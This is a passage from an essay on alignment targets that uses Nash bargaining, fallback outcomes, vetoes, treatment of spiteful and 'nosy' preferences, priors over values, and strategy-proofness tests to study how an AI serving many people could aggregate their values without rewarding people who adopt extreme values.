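Another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows that equal ownership alone does not make the fallback independent of values. One theory favours more births and the other fewer. If talks fail, the first spends its half of the money on a fertility programme and the second spends its half on contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would prefer spending all the money on bed nets against malaria to this outcome. In the example, spending all the money on fertility is worth 10 to the first theory and −10 to the second, contraception is worth the reverse, and bed nets are worth 3 to both. The fallback is then worth 0 to each, and the Nash rule puts all the money into bed nets.

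Suppose the bargainers are people instead of theories. Ann wants more births, and Ben at first cares only about bed nets. If talks fail, she spends her half of the money on fertility and he spends his on nets. Neither can do better than this without the other doing worse, so half the money goes to nets. If Ben then comes to want fewer births, all the money goes to nets. The change in his values doubles what he gets by his original values, even though he spends nothing on contraception.

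The trolls can do the same. If they own 1% of the resources and can do harm in proportion to what they spend, the fallback is worth 0.99 − 0.01h to the rest, as it was under the random dictatorship, so the trolls would get the same share as before. An equal division therefore works as a fallback only if it includes protection from interference.

### Ruling out gains from making others worse off

The philosopher David Gauthier built such a protection into the theory of bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from what self-interested people would agree to. He required them to start from a position that satisfies what he called the Lockean proviso. Roughly, nobody may make others worse off, compared with having had no dealings with them, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. This rules out starting from a state of nature in which people have already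 robbed and attacked each other, or from a "threat point" at which each tries to harm the others as much as possible.

The proviso would remove h from the trolls' fallback, because everyone else would not have been in hell if the trolls had never interacted with them. It would be harder to apply to Matthew the trumpeter and Luke the pianist. Either could have played every evening in peace if he had lived alone, but they cannot both have that.

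Gauthier measured "worse off" by people's own utility. By that measure, if Ben came to feel injured whenever Ann felled one of her own trees, her felling would break the proviso, and his new feeling would improve his bargaining position. A chooser behind a thick veil cannot use people's own utility and would instead have to list protected things, such as people's bodies, liberty and property, much as Rawls used a list of primary goods.

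A clever enough AI could find ways around such a list. For example, the tormented minds in Cederborg's thought experiment hurt a heretic without touching the heretic's body or property. But a fallback can be an assumption about what would happen, so the chooser can stipulate that nobody uses their share to hurt anyone in such ways.

Ann and Ben's wood illustrates the effect of this sort of fallback. Earlier, a court would have sold the wood if they could not agree, and Ben gained 3 by coming to see any felling as a desecration. Suppose instead that, if they could not agree, each would own half of the wood and do as they liked with it. Ann would fell her half and Ben would leave his standing. This is the same as the plan to fell half, which is worth 7 to each of them. After Ben's change of heart, his favourite plan is still to fell nothing, but Ann refuses because that is worth only 2 to her.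 Without lotteries, they are left with the fallback, and Ben gains nothing.

If lotteries are allowed, Ben loses by changing his values. He is now so opposed to any felling that he would accept a 6/7 chance that Ann fells everything in return for a 1/7 chance that she fells nothing. The Nash rule chooses this lottery, which is worth 4 by his original values, compared with the 7 he would have had if he hadn't changed.

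This protection depends on whether the thing in dispute can be divided. Ann and Ben can each have half a wood, but there is no obvious way to give everyone their own share of a policy on factory farming.

### Measuring gains from the worst case

Another candidate fallback on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's list is each person's worst available outcome. This may differ from person to person, so the fallback need not be something that could really happen. A chooser behind the veil could specify this rule because it treats everyone alike, but the AI would have to know people's values to apply it.

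It can also greatly change the result. Suppose Ann cares about suffering anywhere in the world, while Ben cares only about his own neighbourhood. The table gives Ann's gain, then Ben's, under two plans, with the product in brackets.

| Gains measured from | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 2, 10 (20) | 4, 6 (24) | B |
| Each person's worst case | 10,002, 12 (about 120,000) | 10,004, 8 (about 80,000) | A |

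Plan B doubles Ann's gain when gains are measured from the status quo. When they are measured from a worst case that she rates at −10,000, plan B raises her gain by only 0.02%, so her preference has almost no effect and the rule picks the plan Ben prefers. Ann could get plan B back by becoming so indifferent to distant catastrophes that her worst case was less than 2 units below the status quo. Using the worst case as the fallback therefore rewards people for no longer caring about the worst outcomes.

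Setting the fallback at each theory's worst case also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a funder is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all species and one that counts only humans. The serious proposals include cash transfers, worth 10 to each theory, and eradicating a disease, worth 15 to the first and 9 to the second. Another option is to inject rats with random chemicals, worth −50 to the first and 0 to the second. With equal weights, the funder should eradicate the disease if the rat experiment is left off the list, but choose cash transfers if it is included. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by excluding any option that another option beats for everyone before looking for the worst case.

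### People who refuse every agreement

The Nash rule gives each person a veto over agreements that leave them below their fallback, and with billions of people somebody will probably use it. One proposed repair to parliamentary CEV runs into this problem. It keeps the random dictator but lets delegates vote only for outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no such AI. This rules out hell, but *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that it also rules out every other outcome, because anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, will be worse for someone.

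Two people are enough to rule out every possible AI. Suppose one believes that an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is so unethical that having no AI would be better, and the other is a heretic who does not want to be punished. Neither person has to be malicious for such a conflict to arise. Cederborg also gives the example of an ancient temple whose stones were reused in a later temple, which is now in ruins too. One person thinks that any AI able to restore the older temple must do so, another thinks the same about the later one, and each would prefer no AI to one that failed to do this.

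A powerful AI could offer some people enough to change their minds. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have 20 cakes to share, and the fanatic resents each cake that goes to a heretic as much as he enjoys one himself. If he gets 11 cakes and the heretics get one each, he still gains the equivalent of two cakes, so everyone is better off. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other in ordinary life. But one person who would refuse any offer is enough to block every agreement.

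Extrapolation might also remove such convictions, but again it would have to work on everyone. Another suggestion is to measure gains from a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that nobody can object to its mere existence. But some people might object to an unethical AI only if it acts, and they would still refuse.

Lotteries do not necessarily help. Suppose the fanatic gains 1 if the AI punishes the heretic and loses 1 if it does not, while the heretic loses 100 if punished and gains 1 otherwise. The fanatic will accept a lottery only if the chance of punishment is at least 50%, and the heretic only if it is about 1% or less.

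The replies probably work for most people who now say they would never compromise. They seem unlikely to work for all eight billion people, so Cederborg's conclusion is hard to avoid if everybody has a veto. The AI would then carry out the fallback, so choosing the fallback would amount to choosing the outcome. This is another argument for equal shares with protection from interference, which people could live with if they never reached an agreement. If the fallback were no AI, a single hold-out would make the whole project pointless.

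A designer who wants more than the fallback has to weaken the veto. The AI could go ahead with any agreement that, say, 95% of people prefer to the fallback. Ben would then gain nothing by refusing alone, and he might lose, because the AI could leave out whoever was hardest to please. But a movement with more than 5% of the population could still block an agreement, and everyone else could agree to take everything from a smaller movement.

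The designer could instead keep the veto but exclude anyone who would reject everything the others could accept. This creates a strong incentive to be almost impossible to satisfy. In the original division of 100 units, if Ben values no deal at d units, he gets 50 + d/2. He gets 95 units at d = 90 and nearly everything just below d = 100. Above 100, the AI excludes him and Ann gets it all. Cederborg expects that people who can only just be bribed would dominate such a bargain. Ben would be taking a risk, because he might not know how much Ann would concede, but he could gain more than under any of the fixed fallbacks above.

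The remaining option is to let some people end up below their fallback. Behind a veil, people may reasonably accept this, because each person is much more likely to suffer from somebody else's veto than to benefit from their own. But the Nash rule cannot handle losses. It works without a scale only because everyone gains, and a rule that weighs one person's loss against another's gain needs scale factors, which depend on people's values.

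One way around this is to guarantee everyone a minimum level of resources rather than utility. Nobody could end up with less than an equal share or lose their protection from interference, but a person who still had both could not block an agreement merely because they disliked it. Ben could not raise this minimum by changing his values. In the case of the wood, he would keep his own half and have no veto over what Ann did with hers. The AI would still have to decide whether to consider his distress about her trees when it looked for an agreement.

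## Preferences about other people, and whether a chooser behind the veil would count them

Many values, like Ben's objection to the felling of Ann's trees, concern what happens to people who don't share them. A missionary wants strangers to be saved, and an opponent of factory farming wants it to stop on other people's land.

Values of this kind can pay. Take the original 100 units, with equal weights and nothing for either person if talks fail, and let Ben come to dislike each unit that Ann gets as much as he likes each of his own. If his share is y and hers is x, his utility is y − x. The Nash rule maximises x(y − x) and gives him 75 units, 25 more than before. In general, if he dislikes Ann's units s times as much as he likes his own, he gets

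50 + 50s/(1 + s).

He would get the same share if he came to value no deal at 100s/(1 + s) units, so spite raises his share just as his pride did. Kindness lowers it. If Ben comes to value each of Ann's units a quarter as much as his own, he gets only 33 units.

If the fallback gives everyone an equal share and protection from interference, Ben gets 50 in all these cases, because Ann already has 50 and need not accept less. But that fallback does not settle disputes over things that cannot be divided into shares. And if the AI takes away people's vetoes, it has to decide directly how much one person's wishes about another should count.

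### Values that reach into other worlds

Demski shows in *Geometric UDT* (2025) that choosing in ignorance can itself favour these values. The post is about Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses a single policy, a plan for what to do after every possible observation, and never revises the probabilities it started with. It therefore settles its policy before learning what people value, much like a chooser behind a veil who has only a prior over values.

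In Demski's example, people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the AI will find out which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The table gives the expected utility of each policy, first if people care only about the world they are in, and then if they care equally about both possible worlds.

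| Policy | Values concern their own world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

In the first case, the AI does best by learning what people value and providing it. In the second, it does best by making rainbows everywhere, even if it learns that people love puppies. Demski calls values of the second kind "nosy neighbors".

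Caring about a world that does not exist is less odd than it may seem, because the real world can contain evidence of what would have happened in the other one. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. Demski's example is caring about the Game of Life, a simple mathematical model of cells that live and die, in the abstract, not just when it is running on a screen. Human values may well be nosy, so he doesn't want to give such hypotheses a probability of zero.

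Rainbows win partly because they are easier to make and partly because the rainbow hypothesis concerns both worlds. If only the rainbow hypothesis concerned both worlds, the four figures would be 45, 100, 50 and 95, so the AI would still make rainbows everywhere. If only the puppy hypothesis did, the AI would make whatever people turned out to value. In the puppy world, the AI compares the 90 that puppies are worth under the puppy hypothesis with what rainbows there are worth under the rainbow hypothesis. It makes rainbows if they are worth more than 90, even if the puppy hypothesis doesn't concern the rainbow world.

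### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's remedy is a Nash bargain between the hypotheses, optionally weighted by their probabilities. The fallback is what an agent that learns from evidence would do, which here means making puppies if people turn out to value puppies.

In the example, rainbows can only replace puppies, so no policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, and the AI makes whatever people value. A trade would be possible if puppies were easier to make in some parts of the rainbow world and rainbows in some parts of the puppy world.

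The chosen policy still maximises expected utility, but under the prior that the bargain implies. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and contrasts it with the "honest" prior, which is what the designer believes. In the example, learning is as good as rainbows everywhere when the puppy hypothesis has a probability of 10/19, or about 53%, instead of 50%.

Demski acknowledges that the remedy fails when two hypotheses are exact or approximate opposites. If one utility function is the negative of another, anything that raises one lowers the other, so an eligible policy leaves both at their fallback. Both gains are then zero, so the product of all the gains is zero, however much a policy would improve outcomes under every other hypothesis. A commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this, and Demski confirmed that it is.

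A very broad prior, like those machine learning methods often produce, might contain the opposite of every hypothesis. No policy could then improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without being worse under another. Demski suggests looking for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, and ignoring the rest. That would solve the technical problem, but somebody would have to choose the coalition.

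Another commenter thought there was nothing to fix. If people care equally about both worlds under either hypothesis, it doesn't matter which world is real, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agrees that this would be right if what people want were best described as an even split between puppies and rainbows, but he has in mind people who are unsure of their true values. If they turned out to love puppies, rainbows everywhere would be a catastrophe the AI could easily have avoided. The commenter replied that nosiness undermines this distinction, since people with nosy values would be just as happy to impose them on versions of themselves who valued something else.

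For Demski, the main question is whether to maximise an explicit estimate of expected utility or to choose what one knows is better by one's true values, whatever they are. The commenter's argument is hard to fault if the utilities describe everything people care about. It is less persuasive if people also want an AI to do what they themselves value, a preference the example leaves out.

### From hypotheses to people

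Demski's hypotheses are competing guesses about a single set of values, and at most one guess is right. Applying his argument to people who disagree is an inference, because all of those people exist. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a garden. Ann values having puppies in hers at 90, and Ben values having rainbows in his at 100. If neither cares about the other's garden, an AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities gives each what they want. But if Ben also values rainbows in Ann's garden at 100, the AI puts rainbows in both, for a total of 200 instead of 190. Ann then gets no puppies, even though she has no preferences about Ben's garden.

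The problem can arise without simulations or imaginary worlds, so it is probably more common among people than among hypotheses. Applied to people, Demski's remedy is a Nash bargain in which everyone keeps control of their own garden if they reach no agreement. Ann would then have her puppies unless she agreed to something else.

The commenter's objection also applies here. If Ann and Ben both care about both gardens, someone with an equal chance of being either expects 100 from rainbows everywhere and 95 from giving each garden to its owner, so Harsanyi's impartial observer would choose rainbows. But one of two real people is certain to bear the loss, and Ann gains nothing from having had a chance of being Ben.

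If Ben originally cared only about his own garden, he doesn't profit from becoming nosy in this example, because rainbows in Ann's garden are worth nothing by his original values, the measure used so far. But his spite did bring him a real profit in the division of 100 units. The concern here is that people who want to run everyone's lives would get more of what they want than people who are content to run their own.

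### The chance of turning out to be malicious

A chooser who might turn out to be anyone has a reason to ignore malicious preferences, since most people do not have them. Let q be the chance of being malicious, and suppose the AI is considering a harm that would give each malicious person a gain of g and everyone else a loss of l. The chooser accepts the harm only if

q × g > (1 − q) × l.

At q = 0.01, the gain to a malicious person would have to be more than 99 times the loss to anyone else.

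This looks like strong protection, but it depends on everyone else suffering the loss. If each malicious person has a single victim, the chance of being a victim is no greater than the chance of being malicious. The calculation also turns against minorities when most people are hostile to them:

| Situation | Chance of being malicious | Chance of being a victim | Gain must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
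| 1% harm everyone else | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 times the loss |
| 1% harm one victim each | 0.01 | 0.01 | The loss |
| 51% harm the other 49% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.96 times the loss |
| 99% harm the other 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | About a hundredth of the loss |

In the last case, a chooser who cares only about their own prospects would let the majority persecute the minority for a fairly small pleasure. This test is the same as comparing total utilities, so a veil adds nothing to the familiar objection that utilitarianism can sacrifice a few people to benefit many.

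The test also needs a common scale for g and l, because they belong to different people. It also needs an estimate of q, which a chooser behind a thick veil can get only from a prior over values. If the AI applied the test to each proposed harm, people could get their way by becoming more malicious, which would raise g.

The chooser could avoid that last problem by considering malice in general and writing a rule that the AI must ignore it. This is less clean than writing down a constant weight, because the AI would have to examine people's values to apply the rule. But nobody would gain by acquiring a malicious preference, because the AI would ignore it.

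Rawls reaches a similar rule without calculating any odds. As *Rawls's Theory of Justice* explains, his principles of justice limit people's aims before anyone asks how to satisfy them. In his words, "interests requiring the violation of justice have no value." A sadist's wishes therefore count for nothing, however strong or widely shared they are.

### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi's utilitarianism normally accepts people's own preferences as the final test of what is good for them, a principle he calls preference autonomy. But de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, points out that Harsanyi excludes "all clearly anti-social preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice". Harsanyi justifies the exclusion by appealing to the human sympathy on which he thinks utilitarian morality rests. This is a moral argument, not a prediction about what a self-interested person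 would choose behind a veil, since that person might turn out to be a sadist and so might want sadistic preferences counted.

De Vita asks how Harsanyi can justify excluding any preferences without departing from preference autonomy. Harsanyi's other restrictions on preferences do not seem to provide a justification. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he argues that what should count is what people would want if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He also sets aside spurious preferences, such as those of someone who washes their hands compulsively or only pretends to like what is fashionable. But a sadist could be well informed, calm and entirely sincere, so an AI would need a separate rule to ignore sadism.

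That rule would need a clear boundary, and Ben's original pride is hard to classify. If he finds a small share insulting because Ann gets a large one, his feeling may be envy, and excluding it would remove his original gain of 20 units. It may not be envy if he simply thinks that accepting so little is beneath him. Resentment is even harder to classify. Someone who has lived under segregation may resent the people who enforced it, and ignoring that resentment would exclude a just complaint along with the unjust ones.

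De Vita notes that liberal societies usually deal with hostile preferences by protecting certain interests in a bill of rights, sometimes backed by judges who can overturn laws. A fallback that protects people from interference works similarly. It removes the need to decide why someone wants to interfere, but somebody still has to decide which interests to protect.

By 1995 Harsanyi had gone further and proposed ignoring all external preferences, including kind ones. The term comes from Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and refers to what a person wants other people to do or get, as distinct from what they want to do or get themselves. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, Dworkin wanted to ignore external preferences to avoid double counting.

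*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng, 1999) illustrates this with two people whose welfare the AI can measure on a common scale. The first cares only about her own welfare. The second's utility is his own welfare plus half of hers.

| Option | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

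Adding up utilities favours y, because it counts the first person's welfare one and a half times. Ng thinks society should choose x, since total welfare already includes hers in full.

Double counting also gives members of a group an incentive to care more about one another. If 100 members of a movement each come to value the others' welfare at a tenth of their own, and their scale factors do not change, a sum of utilities counts each member's welfare 10.9 times. They could gain more influence this way than most people could by becoming malicious.

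Under the Nash rule, being kind instead reduces a person's influence. The next table shows Ben's share of the 100 units, assuming nobody gets any if talks fail.

| Ben's view of a unit for Ann | Count all preferences | Leave out malice | Leave out all external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as one for him is good | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Half as bad | 67 | 50 | 50 |
| Indifferent | 50 | 50 | 50 |
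| A quarter as good as one for him | 33 | 33 | 50 |

Leaving out only malicious preferences removes Ben's reason to become spiteful but gives him a reason to stop being kind. By his original, kind values, an equal split is worth 62.5 to him, while the split his kindness produces is worth only 50. Leaving out all external preferences removes both incentives.

Ng would not leave out every preference about other people. He distinguishes pure concern for others from feelings about them. To show that pure concern exists, he imagines a devil who offers two buttons. One gives the chooser 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell, and the other gives the chooser 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion. The chooser will forget the decision at once, so guilt cannot affect their happiness, but Ng thinks most people would still press the second button. An AI that already counts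 everyone's welfare can ignore pure concern. Grief is different because it makes the grieving person's own life worse. If a lottery must decide which of two people dies, most onlookers would hope to save the one with a large and loving family, since her death would cause more suffering.

Ng's distinction is reasonable as an account of welfare, but it brings back part of the problem. If grief counts because it is a feeling, then Ben's anguish at the felling of Ann's trees seems to count too, and so does a sadist's enjoyment. Ng accepts that society may have to ignore some genuine feelings because counting them would have bad side effects, presumably including encouraging people to cultivate such feelings.

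Ignoring external preferences also has a major drawback. Most opposition to factory farming concerns what happens to animals, and an AI that ignored this opposition might count only farmers' incomes and what people like to eat. The argument about double counting applies here only if the AI already counts the animals' welfare in its own right.

### Requiring the other person's approval

Cederborg suggests a narrower filter in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would count a preference about another person only if it is a concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. Fanatics could then no longer threaten heretics with punishment, since the AI would ignore their wish to punish.

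This also works on the trolls who wanted resources. Once the AI ignores their taste for harm, the harm h is zero, and they get 1%, in proportion to their numbers. If a wish that Ann have fewer units counts as a preference about Ann, Ben no longer gains from his spite, because she would not approve of it. His kindness still counts as concern and still leaves him with 17 fewer units.

Cederborg presents the rule as a starting point for many possible designs and argues that any common-sense reading of its terms would remove the fanatics' threat. He thinks the underlying problem is that Steve lacks influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts, and that this problem affects any AI that does what a group wants, because billions of other people will always outnumber Steve. He considers that influence necessary for a safe design but does not claim that it is sufficient.

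Several details of the rule could still let malicious preferences count. The first part lets concern for Steve count even if he objects. That might include the preferences of an inquisitor who sincerely believes that pain will save Steve's soul, or of a movement that taught its members to believe this. Extrapolation could correct a factual mistake about what happens after death, but it might not change a conviction that suffering is good for people.

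Dropping the first part and always requiring approval would stop the inquisitor, but it would also let an addict keep his mother's wish for his recovery from counting at all. Steve might also gain by approving of less, since approval depends on his values. If Ann's wish for an equal split counted as a preference about him, he could remove it from the bargain by coming to disapprove of it.

The rule's effect therefore depends on what makes a preference "about" someone. Ben might want Ann's trees to stand because he cares about the trees, and then her approval seems irrelevant. A fanatic might want the AI to create heretical minds and torment them, without caring whether Steve suffers as a result. Cederborg applies the rule to the individuals whose wishes the AI is meant to serve, and the new minds would not be among them. Steve might still make large concessions to prevent their torment, so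 the fanatic's threat could return unless the rule also protected minds that do not exist yet.

Any filter that judges motives risks paternalism. Harsanyi deals with expensive tastes by counting a person's "true" preferences instead of the ones they show. De Vita objects that a policymaker could start with the outcome they favour and then decide that everyone's true preferences support it. An AI that decided which wishes showed real concern for other people would have the same freedom, and people would struggle to check its decisions. Writing the categories down behind the veil would limit this freedom but not remove it, because the AI would still have to classify each preference.

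The remaining objection is that excluding these values may be unfair to people who sincerely hold them. Cederborg concedes that his argument would not persuade someone who hates all humans and wants them hurt, or someone who only wants a powerful AI as soon as possible and doesn't care which. He addresses it to everyone else. A chooser behind a veil could reply that the hater keeps the same weight, resources and protection as anybody else and loses only his claim on other people's lives, which seems fair if he has other things to live for.

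This answer is less satisfactory for someone who cares only about hurting others. After the filter, he is indifferent between all outcomes, so his gain is always zero. The Nash product is then zero for every option, and one such person would stop the AI from choosing between them. To avoid this, the AI has to leave him out of the product, so the equal weight the chooser gave him has no effect.

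## Computing weights and fallback before values are known

The results so far suggest an order in which a designer could set the terms of a bargain behind a veil. The designer would:

1. list the people whose values will count, as of a fixed date;
2. write down which preferences the AI will ignore, such as a wish to see other people suffer;
3. name the fallback outcome, such as equal shares of resources with protection from interference, and decide whether people's feelings about having no agreement will affect how the AI measures their gains;
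4. write down a number for each person's weight;
5. choose a rule for combining values, and a way of setting the scale if the rule needs one;
6. test these settings on simulated value profiles, and revise them if someone could gain a lot by adopting different values.

The AI would compute the weights and fallback before reading anyone's real values. The order of the decisions matters because the early ones affect the later ones. If the AI ignores malice, for example, the fallback has less to protect people from. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives a reason to prefer a bargain to a sum of normalised utilities, because the sum can leave some people worse off than they would be with no compromise.

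### Why equal weights need almost no computation

A prior over values gives a probability to each possible value profile. It treats people as interchangeable if swapping two people's values never changes the probability. For example, a profile in which Ann wants to fell the wood and Ben wants to keep it is then as likely as the reverse. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes a similar assumption, called anonymity, under which what a player believes and wants depends on the player's type and not on which player they are.

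Suppose the designer scores each set of weights by how well it does on average over such a prior, without favouring anyone by name. Every profile is as likely as the same profile with Ann and Ben swapped, so a weight of 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben must score the same as 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, and no amount of computation would give the designer a reason to favour Ann.

This does not quite prove that the weights should be equal. A designer who cared only about removing the gain from adopting values could draw one person by lot and give them all the weight. But risk aversion usually favours equality. If Ann and Ben divide 100 units, and each gets utility equal to the square root of their share, equal weights give each of them 7.07. Weights of 2 and 1 give one of them 8.16 and the other 5.77, so a chooser with an equal chance of being either has an expected utility of 6.97. With n people, the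 designer can give each a weight of 1/n.

### Groups, future people and copies

The argument fails if the designer knows something about people that predicts their values. Suppose the list shows that Ann lives in a timber town, where 80% of people want to cut down the wood, and that Ben lives in a city, where 20% do. Ann and Ben are no longer interchangeable, and a designer who wanted to save the wood could give less weight to everyone in the town. The weights would still be constants, but they would favour some values almost as effectively as if the designer had known each person's values. People could also increase their own weight by moving to the city.

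The obvious remedy is to list only what the AI needs to identify each person, but this does not help people who are missing from the list. Leaving out the timber town gives its residents a weight of zero, so the decision about whom to list can matter more than any of the weights. That decision is also hard to make from behind a veil, because whoever draws up the list knows whether they are on it.

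Future people are harder to list, because nobody knows how many there will be and the AI's own decisions will affect who is born. If the list leaves them out, everyone on it could agree to save nothing for them, as Rawls saw. If people instead get a full weight at birth, movements have a reason to grow. A movement with 10% of the population that doubles in size while everyone else's numbers stay the same ends up with about 18% of the weight.

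Taking children's weight from their parents' would remove this reward. If a couple with a weight of 1 each had four children and split their weight equally among the family, all six would have a weight of 1/3. But the children would count for less than other people because of a choice they didn't make. Alternatively, we could reserve a fixed total weight for future people and appoint a delegate to represent them. The delegate would need a prior over what future people will value, and a movement could influence that prior by how it raises its children.

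If people ever become able to run as software, copying will raise the same problem in a purer form. Suppose 100 people with linear utility share 100 units, and one of them makes nine copies of herself. If each copy gets a full weight, she and her copies together receive about 9.2 units instead of 1. If they share her original weight, they still receive 1, because splitting a party and its weight into identical parts doesn't change a weighted Nash bargain.

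Having the copies share one vote seems right on the day she makes them. It seems less fair 20 years later, when ten people with different lives and opinions would each have a tenth of a vote. Fixing the list of voters on a set date avoids this problem for a single bargain. An AI that kept settling disputes would need to update the list, and people could plan around the updates.

### Choosing a prior over values

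If the prior treats people as interchangeable, they get equal weights whatever the rest of the prior looks like. The designer still needs a prior for tasks such as rationing strong claims, judging how many people could tolerate a proposed fallback, and simulating value profiles for the test.

The most neutral candidate treats every possible utility function alike. This is hard to define, because utility has no natural unit or zero. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) rescales each person's utilities for m options so that they add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. Each set of preferences, except complete indifference, which the paper leaves out, is then a point on a sphere. A uniform distribution over the sphere gives equal areas equal probability.

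Other ways of rescaling would produce other distributions, so Durand and colleagues looked for a reason to prefer the sphere. Suppose Ben persuades Ann to share his preferences, and her preferences move to his along the shortest path. Durand and colleagues require that if Ann and Ben agree about a pair of lotteries at the start, they agree about it throughout, and that the distance measure treats all options symmetrically. With four or more options, the ordinary distance on a sphere is the only smooth measure that meets both conditions, up to a choice of unit.

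This rescaling gives everyone's utilities the same spread, as variance normalisation does. But Durand and colleagues warn against using it to compare one person's utility with another's. It shows how similar two people's preferences are but not who cares more, so a uniform prior does not supply the scale needed for that comparison.

Whoever lists the options can influence this prior, although nobody can do so by changing their values. With three plans for the wood, each has a one in three chance of being a simulated person's favourite. If somebody replaces "fell none" with three slightly different versions of it, the chance that one of them is the favourite rises to three in five.

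A uniform prior is also unrealistic. Durand and colleagues intend it as a neutral reference point, not a description of what people want. It makes every set of preferences as likely as its opposite, so simulated people are as likely to hate a cure for cancer as to welcome it. With many options, nearly every simulated person's preferences look like random noise. Bob, who wanted exactly one of 10²⁰ options, would almost never appear, so a designer who relied on this prior might conclude that variance normalisation was safe.

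The designer could get a more realistic estimate by surveying the real population and removing names. If the designer knows that 30% of people oppose felling, but not which 30%, everyone is still interchangeable, so the weights stay equal. The chooser would then be behind something closer to Harsanyi's thin veil, and people's values could affect every setting that depends on the estimate.

One person usually has little influence on such an estimate. If each of n people's values has a probability of 1/n, Ben can change the probability of any set of values by at most 1/n. Suppose the designer simulates groups of k people and gives each group a score between 0 and M. Ben's values affect the score only if he is among the k people drawn, which has a probability of at most k/n, so he can change the average score by at most

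M × k/n.

With a million people and simulated groups of ten, this limit is 0.001% of the maximum score. The limit is useless if each simulated group is as large as the population. It also fails if the designer looks at the worst case instead of the average, because one real person with Bob's values is enough to put Bob in the simulations. A movement with 5% of the population can change the probabilities by five percentage points. Using a survey taken before anyone knew how it would be used would prevent this.

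The designer could also assume that simple values are more likely, by writing each set of values as a computer program and halving its probability for every extra bit in the shortest version. People could not shift this prior by changing their values, but they could by choosing the programming language. Someone who added a command that shortened the description of their own values by 10 bits would make those values 1,024 times as likely relative to the rest. Simplicity is also a poor guide to what people want. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is much simpler than what almost anyone values, and the opposite of any utility function is almost as simple as the original because it needs little more than an added minus sign.

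The population estimate therefore seems best for judging a fallback that real people will live under. To find weaknesses, the designer should probably add extreme values by hand, even if they are rare, because people would have the most reason to adopt them.

### Testing the settings on simulated people

In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for a good set of rules. The designer lists the values each person might have, gives them probabilities and chooses a measure of success. The computer then looks for the set with the best average result among those under which nobody gains by misreporting their values.

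If the rule has to pick a definite outcome for each profile, this problem is NP-complete, even for two people, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If the rule may use lotteries, the problem becomes much easier. The unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome under each profile. Everyone's expected utility is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so the standard technique of linear programming can find the best rule.

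Conitzer and Sandholm give a small example, adapted here to Ann and Ben. It has three options, and Ben is equally likely to have ordinary or intense values. All utilities are on a common scale.

| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, with ordinary values | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben, with intense values | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A rule that maximises total utility chooses Z if Ben's values are ordinary and X if they are intense. The total averages 6, but Ben gets 0 when his values are ordinary and could get 1 by making them intense. If he always did so, the average total would fall to 4.5, judged by his original values.

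Without lotteries, the best strategy-proof rule chooses Y if Ben is ordinary and X if he is intense, and the average total is 5. With lotteries, the AI can toss a coin between Y and Z when Ben is ordinary. He then expects 1, which is no less than he would get by becoming intense, and the average total is 5.5. Removing Ben's incentive to become intense therefore lowers the average total from 6 to 5.5, which is still higher than if he had acted on the incentive.

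The method guarantees nothing about values that the designer did not list. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this an advantage because a rule that only has to work for a limited set of preferences may not be subject to the impossibility theorems about strategy-proof rules. But it is a weakness in an AI that serves a whole society, because a movement could look for values that the designer overlooked. The calculation also becomes impractical for large groups. Ten people with ten possible sets of values each produce ten billion combinations.

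Conitzer and Sandholm also explain how to turn any rule into one that nobody can manipulate. The AI reads Ben's real values, works out which misstatement of them would help him most if everyone else also misstated theirs to their own advantage, and feeds that misstatement into the original rule. Ben then has no reason to change his values, because the AI already exaggerates for him whenever that would help him. But the results are just as bad as if people had done the exaggerating themselves.

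With a large population, the designer can instead compare a few settings on a random sample of profiles. For each profile, the computer replaces one person's values with various alternatives and records the most that person could gain, judged by their original values. The designer then weighs this gain against the welfare lost under that setting. Paul Dütting and colleagues did something similar for auctions in 2019, when they trained neural networks to raise revenue and penalised them for how much bidders could gain by misreporting.

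Such a test might work as follows for Ann and Ben, who have 100 units to divide. Suppose each has a 90% chance of valuing the no-deal outcome at 0 units and a 10% chance of being proud, which means sincerely valuing it at 60. The AI uses the equal-weight Nash rule but counts each person's no-deal value only up to a limit. If the limit is 20 and only one person is proud, that person gets 60 units and the other gets 40.

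| Limit on the value of no deal | Largest gain from becoming proud | Average shortfall for sincerely proud people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| No limit | 30 | 0 |

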